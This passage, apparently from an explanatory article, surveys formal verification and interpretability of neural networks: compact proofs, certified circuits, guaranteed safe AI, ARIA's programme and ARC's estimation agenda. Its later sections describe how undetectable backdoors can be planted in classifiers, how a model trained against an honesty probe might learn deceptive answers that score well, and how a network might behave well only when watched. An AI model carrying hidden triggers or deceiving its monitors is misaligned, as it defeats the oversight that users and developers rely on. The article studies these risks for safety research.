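The direct path, which bypasses the attention head, contributes almost nothing to the answer. The last two rows use the same simplification of this path and differ only in how they bound the error. The cruder method gives a vacuous bound, one that is true but too loose to be useful.

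Separating averages reduces the kind of precision loss that occurs when the two terms of x − x are bounded separately. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum is z, so its minimum is 0. Minimizing the two parts separately gives a lower bound of −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. Gross and colleagues move the second part's average over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is at least −0.5, so the lower bound is 0, which is the exact minimum.

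The explanation also has to fit the individual network. Proofs of the same length usually gave better guarantees for transformers whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely.

These proofs concern average accuracy over all sequences, which allows some wrong answers. They bound the worst case within each group of inputs and add up the groups, so the same strategy could check that no input leads to a certain error. Gross told Filan that the bounds might then be much worse.

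### Errors without structure

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network described as unimportant with zeros or average values, and check whether the network still works. A proof requires replacing those parts with the worst values they could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

The difference is large when many small errors combine. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but they would add up to 10 if all the signs agreed. A proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to allow for a sum of 10.

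This problem limited how short the Max-of-K proofs could get. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only this pattern causes little error. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them and then bound the combined error. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee becomes vacuous.

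Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors because they know of no pattern that would rule out the worst combination. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why these errors stay small from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to fix the problem.

Changing the network might help, and in the interview Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Noise from parts of the network that are useful on other inputs is harder to remove. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they rarely interfere much, but proving this for 10,000 directions means comparing about 50 million pairs. Gross suggested choosing the directions systematically, so that a short proof could bound their overlap. He said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling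 up.

### Later compact proofs

The Max-of-K transformers have no feed-forward layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained one with 512 ReLU neurons, in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. For each of a handful of frequencies k, the layer approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

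taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve.

The explanation leads to a simple error bound because the curve's slope is never more than 2. With 100 evenly spaced rectangles, for example, the total error is at most about 0.2, while the peak is 0.67. Computing such a bound takes time proportional to the size of the layer and doesn't require running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. However, Yip and colleagues had a modest goal. They bounded the error in the layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole network, and counted any relative error below 100% as non-vacuous.

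Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to choose between explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier groups had reached different conclusions about the algorithm that networks use for this task. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, it gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network.

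The paper's own explanation did better. It implies that the idealised network treats all input pairs symmetrically, so a single run gives its margin on every pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For most of the others, the guaranteed accuracy was near 0%. Inspection showed that many of these networks work differently from the explanation, and the failed proofs had helped to reveal this.

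Gross sees a use for this in automated interpretability, where it is hard to tell whether an AI system has labeled a network's neurons correctly. If the system produces a proof instead, anyone can measure the proof's length and the tightness of its bound.

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically, using a language model for children's stories with 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the model's activations at many layers as a combination of shared features, ideally with only a few active at once. The proof starts from the answer that these features predict and bounds the crosscoder's error layer by layer:

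new error ≤ K · (previous error) + (error added at this layer),

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

The bounds were non-vacuous within a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the added error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. Whole-model guarantees therefore still cover only one-layer networks on tasks with an exact mathematical definition.

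### Which pixels settle the answer

An explanation can also concern a single decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, look for a set of pixels sufficient to determine an image classifier's answer, so that the class stays the same however the other pixels change within a given radius. The search starts with all the pixels fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping a pixel fixed only if freeing it could change the class.

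This takes at least one verification query per pixel, so Bassan and colleagues run the queries on smaller networks in which CORA has merged similar neurons. For each class, the merged network outputs an interval that contains the original network's score. A set that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If the merged network is too coarse, the method undoes some of the merging, as in counterexample-guided refinement.

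In a toy example with three inputs, fixing the last two keeps the merged network's scores in separate intervals, [12, 28] and [31, 59]. Fixing only the last input gives [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap. After partial refinement, the intervals become [8, 22] and [37, 55], which no longer overlap, so fixing the last input alone is sufficient.

The table shows how many pixels remained in the explanation when time ran out. The last two columns show how often Anchors and SIS, which rely on sampling, found a set that was actually sufficient. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images.

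| Data set | Time limit | Original network | Merged networks | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 409 pixels | 204 pixels | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 pixels | 308 pixels | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 10,000 s | 502 pixels | 231 pixels | 17% | 6% |

Merging cut total computing time by 36% to 56%. The explanations are still long, since 204 pixels is more than a quarter of an MNIST image.

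### Circuits that match the network over a region

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually set everything outside it to zero or to average values and compare its output with the full network's on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other on every input in a region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference.

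The experiments used image classifiers of the kind found in the annual verification competition. The circuits consist of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other data sets. The table compares circuits chosen by sampling with circuits chosen by proof. "Holds" is the share of sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole region, and it is 100% for the proved circuits.

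| Data set | Sampled circuit | Holds | Proved circuit | Time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second but missed most of the failures. The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to make the match hold everywhere in the region. Hadad and colleagues also proved a version in which the parts outside the circuit can have any values that inputs from a region could give them, instead of fixed values.

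The search removes components one by one, which can leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose one component computes x₂, two others each compute x₁, and the output is the "exclusive or" of all three. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which a one-by-one search cannot miss such combinations.

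A proved circuit is a sound abstraction on its region, since any bound on its output holds for the network after widening by δ. But finding the circuit requires the verifier to bound the full network as well, so the method cannot yet handle networks that are too large for ordinary verification. The proof also doesn't establish that a person's description of what the circuit does is correct.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of edits to the data used to find it. This makes the discovery method more reliable but doesn't bound the network's behaviour on new inputs.

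### Two attention heads in GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies its method to individual attention heads as well as to GPT-2's next-token choices. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. The paper uses 60 sentences that repeat a name to test whether each head's strongest attention target stays the same when all the token vectors change slightly.

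With changes of up to 0.0005 per coordinate, the method certified head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only one (1.7%). Without any changes, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on 36, but the method failed to certify most of those 36. With changes of up to 0.001, it certified head 0.10 on 95% of the sentences, and with changes of up to 0.002, on none.

The bounds in the first layer are quite tight, though loose bounds could explain some of these failures. On a wider test at radius 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, while attacks failed to change the target in 72.7%. The bounds are tight partly because the method keeps the products in the attention scores as polynomials instead of enclosing them between planes.

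An attention head can be stable without being useful. In a tiny transformer with two heads, the one with more stable attention was mostly inert, while the other tracked the input. Across 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the head chosen using the certificates, compared with 78.5% after removing the head chosen using gradients.

The results for later layers are weaker. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases at a radius of 0.0005, while attacks failed in 90.9% of cases. Certification took about 45 minutes per sample.

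Like the next-token certificates, these multi-layer results depend on an error estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor, so a certificate can be false. A fully proved error bound is available, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. The first-layer results for heads 0.1 and 0.10 don't need this estimate.

### Causal abstraction and sound abstraction

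Most work on circuits uses a different notion of abstraction, called causal abstraction. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes it as a match between a network and a simpler causal model. Each variable in the simpler model corresponds to a group of neurons, and changing the group should have the same effect as changing the variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think one group of neurons stores the sum of the first two. They record the group's activations for 3 + 4 + 1 and insert them while the network computes 1 + 1 + 2. If the explanation is right, the output should be 7 + 2 = 9.

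Such a match would give a guarantee if it were exact for every input and every intervention. In practice, researchers test it on chosen inputs or measure average agreement, so the simple model may leave out behaviour that occurs elsewhere. For the network with the narrow spike, the explanation "the output is always 0" would pass almost any random test, but a sound abstraction has to include the spike.

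Ordinary circuit analysis has the same limitation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three criteria for a circuit: it should behave like the full network (faithfulness), still match it when researchers remove the same parts from both (completeness), and contain nothing unnecessary (minimality). A circuit with 20 components has about a million subsets that researchers could remove, and the circuits that algorithms find usually satisfy the criteria only approximately.

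Passing such tests can also be weak evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated earlier intervention experiments on a network for which the tested explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

These methods are still useful because they work on models for which sound bounds are vacuous or unavailable, and a failed intervention can show that an explanation is wrong without any bound on the rest of the network. They also supply the explanations that compact proofs need. Gross and colleagues worked out the Max-of-K algorithm with standard interpretability techniques before writing their proofs, and the two GPT-2 heads had been labeled before anyone tried to certify them.

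A vacuous bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that the explanation that led to a 0% guarantee did describe real structure in the networks. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choosing what to treat as worst-case, and a more careful proof might have given a better bound.

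## Whether the methods can reach alignment properties of large models

An alignment property is a claim that an AI system does what people intend, or at least avoids certain kinds of harm. To prove one, a verifier needs a precise specification and tight enough bounds on the computation. The table shows how these requirements apply to three properties a developer might want to prove.

| Property | Set of inputs | Condition on the output | Bounding the computation |
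|---|---|---|---|
| A filter never passes a listed kind of request | Exact for listed strings, not for meanings | Exact: the filter blocks the request | Feasible for ordinary code and small classifiers |
| A model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Exact: every possible input | Exact only for narrow behaviours | Out of reach for large models |
| A model does not deceive its users | Every conversation, along with what the user believes | No accepted formal definition | Out of reach for large models |

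### Filters for listed requests

Suppose a company that makes DNA to order wants to reject dangerous orders. If it has a list of the exact dangerous sequences, an ordinary program can search each order for them, and a proof about that program can cover every possible order. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that don't need a complex specification.

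Such a proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. DNA can spell most amino acids in several ways, so a protein with 100 amino acids typically has more than 10⁴⁰ spellings. The filter can deal with these by translating each order into a protein before searching. But a slightly altered protein may be just as dangerous, and nobody has a formal rule that separates the harmful alterations from the harmless ones.

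Requests in ordinary language raise the same problem sooner, because a new paraphrase can fall outside the set of inputs the proof covers, as it can with the safeNLP boxes. If the filter is itself a large language model, its size is another obstacle.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern in the input that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. When the misbehaviour is narrow, the absence of a trigger is easy to state. For example, no input of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model produce a certain command. Testing can't establish this. If the trigger is one particular string of 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ candidates, and a tester who tried a trillion per second for a billion years would cover about one in ten billion of them.

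*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that even finding out whether a trigger exists can be infeasible. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can then secretly get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits in it.

One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company alters the classifier to check whether certain digits of an application contain a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. This works for any classifier. Someone who can only submit applications can't find one that the altered classifier treats differently from the original, unless they can forge a signature.

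A bank that reads the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions that stay hidden from someone who has both the weights and the training data. These apply to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Training for both begins by drawing random numbers, and the company draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require efficiently solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For the ReLU networks, the problem is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

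Suppose a fast, sound verifier could usually prove that honestly trained networks of this kind are robust. It could never prove this for a backdoored network, because the network's inputs have close neighbours that get a different answer. The verifier's results would therefore distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, which contradicts the theorem. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no such verifier exists for these training methods.

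A buyer can get around this problem by requiring a proof of robustness instead of trying to detect backdoors. No backdoored network can get a proof that covers its triggers, while certified training produces networks that a fast verifier can often prove robust. For a language model, however, the proof would have to cover every input that might contain a trigger, and current methods don't come close to providing one.

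The theorem also has limits. It assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that a developer's own model will acquire an undetectable trigger by accident. The constructions that hide from someone who can read the weights don't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. They also discuss three defences:

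- The trainer can prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it didn't choose. This takes much more computation than training alone, and it doesn't help if the customer relies on the trainer to design the procedure.
- The customer can train the network a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
- The customer can add random noise to every input. This can disable a backdoor if the customer knows how large the trigger's changes are, but a trainer who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it.

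### Deception

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on more than its words, since a false answer may be an honest mistake and a true one may be misleading. On a common definition, a speaker deceives by trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A proof that a model never does this would need a formal account of the model's beliefs and intentions, and of what the user will conclude.

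Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They note that verifying that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the model. They say a rule against lying raises similar problems. Faster verifiers would not help, because nobody could prove even a ten-neuron network honest without a definition of honesty.

Particular lies are easier to rule out. A few lines of code can stop a chatbot from sending the sentence "I am a human", and a proof can show that the code always works. A specification could also use a learned component, such as a small network that reads the model's activations and scores how likely it is that the model believes its answer. Developers could easily prove that no answer with a low score reaches the user, but this would not prove that the remaining answers are honest. If developers train the model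 to get high scores, it may learn to give deceptive answers that score well. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this risk as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs could nevertheless be central to AI safety. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

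The world model is necessary because people care about outcomes as well as outputs. For example, proofs about single advisories from the collision-avoidance networks didn't rule out collisions.

A world model should ideally be an over-approximation, like a box around a network's activations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, as a set of possible actions instead of a prediction. For example, the model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car can always stop in time. If the set is too large, the proof fails or the car can barely move.

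In this approach, a large model can propose a plan or a program, and the surrounding system can reject anything that comes without a valid proof, so nobody has to verify the model's weights. The model can write the proof itself, since a small trusted program can check it. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether events still fit the world model, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't.

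If a language model can send files only through a gateway program, a proof that the gateway never releases files from a certain folder holds whatever the model does. In effect, the proof replaces the model with the coarsest possible abstraction, one that allows any output. This works for limits on access but not for conditions on what the output means, so the gateway may block every forbidden file and still let through an email that deceives its reader.

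Another proposal is to replace the network with code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a network has learned and writes it in Python. In what he calls a toy example, the network has learned addition, and a proof shows that the code adds any two numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. It is unclear how much of what a language model has learned could fit into code short enough to verify.

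Developers could also train the large model itself to be easier to verify. LipNeXt does this with more than a billion parameters, but it guarantees only that small changes to an image don't affect the predicted class. A language model has to respond to small changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Modelling the world

Sceptics object that a proof applies to symbols, and nobody can precisely model the world in which harm happens. In the case of DNA synthesis, proving that an arbitrary new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated ones. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs of this kind would need something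 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reply is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a machine can make any of the pathogens on a list. That avoids modelling the body, but the guarantee then covers only the listed pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a proof can account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but the value of ε has to be justified, and evidence from ordinary conditions may not apply when a powerful AI system is changing those conditions.

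They also argue more generally that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate world model, so a sufficiently accurate one must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. The attacker's world model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

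Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models even if they are imperfect. But the resulting guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, and some of those assumptions will rest on ordinary evidence.

### Defining harm

A separate objection is that harm has no formal definition, and even a perfect simulation of the world would not determine which outcomes count as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also note that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is easy to require that a car not hit anything, but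 hard to define formally what a pedestrian looks like.

These replies are most convincing for physical systems with a clearly defined kind of accident. A general-purpose assistant can do harm in many ways that have no such definition, and proving the wrong condition does not protect against them.

Hatfield-Dodds also raises a practical objection. He welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work. He argues that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once specifications and tools exist, because developers could reuse them for each new system. That would reduce the disadvantage for systems that fit the specifications, but it wouldn't make a restricted system as useful as a general one.

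### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple led it from its launch in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In late 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the project and moved the £18 million for this work to verification tools. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would more likely than not have selected no team, because ordinary AI progress was expected to supply many of the same capabilities. The programme also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications.

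Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their subjects range from code on Android devices to containing AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

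For now, ARIA is concentrating on software, where the world model can be a description of a computer and many specifications are already clear. This new direction doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible, and ARIA still plans to extend the tools to physical systems and to networks that control them.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made this kind of proof much less work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. The next month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

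The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs and watching for crashes. For 239 of the tests' entry points into the code, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and assume a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that they take up 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point, and few organisations could have paid people to write so many.

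The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The security firm Zellic has since extended this kind of proof to x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program.

The same methods could probably prove that a program for running a language model never crashes. But if that proof held for all possible weights, it would hold for both a harmless model and one with a hidden trigger. To establish anything about the model's behaviour, a proof has to use the model's particular weights.

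Proving alignment properties of large models is harder than proving properties of ordinary code, because programmers usually have a reason why their code works. For instance, a loop stays within a block of memory because the programmer made it stop at the end. A proof can use that reason, even if it takes many lines to write out. Training doesn't supply such reasons, because it adjusts the weights until the outputs look right. The errors may stay small because of a coincidence spread over millions of weights, like the structureless errors that limited compact proofs.

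There is also a theoretical limit. An input that violates a specification is a short proof that the specification is false, but some true specifications of ReLU networks have no short proof in any proof system, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most researchers believe they are different. This follows from the fact that finding a violation is NP-complete. Better search can't find short proofs for those specifications. For others, a short proof may depend on an abstraction that nobody has thought of, and AI could be very useful in finding it.

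AI-written proofs don't remove the need for a good specification either. The OSS-Fuzz project could use nearly the same specification for every program, because no program should crash. More detailed specifications often contain mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and abstractions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends that people say which properties of their software they have proved, instead of calling it "verified".

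### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, accepts that proofs about large networks may not be achievable. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a sound bound. ARC hopes it could still reveal dangerous behaviour too rare to show up in any test.

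The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) illustrates how this works. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ReLU then averages 1/√π, so y averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. This calculation is exact and doesn't require running the network on any input.

If we add a neuron that computes max(0, y − 2.5), its average depends on the whole distribution of y, which is no longer a bell curve. Treating y as a bell curve with the right mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.069, but the true average is 0.117. Correcting for the distribution's lopsidedness gives 0.122, which is much closer. ARC's method for feed-forward networks, cumulant propagation, carries the mean, variance, lopsidedness and similar quantities from layer to layer.

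ARC wants to make estimates without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It illustrates this with a function that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants the function's average over the billion or so numbers up to 2³⁰, and checks 1,000 of them, whose values add up to −40. Ordinary sampling would put the average at −40/1,000, or −0.04. ARC's estimator assumes that the values average to zero and corrects this only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives −40/2³⁰, or almost exactly zero. If a network has been trained to behave well whenever someone is likely to be watching, its behaviour on the tested inputs may not show how it behaves on the rest.

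ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on that algorithm. It has also developed fairly general methods for a wider class of problems, the averages of random products.

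The main difficulty is that trained networks are not random. When an estimate is badly wrong for a trained network, ARC expects some structure in the weights to explain the error, and it wants to give the estimator a description of that structure. It doesn't yet know how to find or encode such descriptions in general, and says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example.

Hidden triggers are a problem for this approach too. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals only what it does. If someone could scramble a network's weights like this, no efficient analysis of the finished network would work in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. That may help a developer who controls the training, but not a customer who receives only the finished weights.

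A low average rate of catastrophe also doesn't rule out a dangerous trigger. If a trigger appears in one in 10³⁸ ordinary prompts, an accurate estimate of the average rate may be close to zero, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt. To account for such attacks, the estimate would have to cover the prompts an attacker might choose.

Estimates, like proofs, need a definition of bad behaviour. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, which the post setting out the plan describes as the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, which might expose deception without a full definition of it. Nobody has yet turned that hope into a precise mathematical conjecture.
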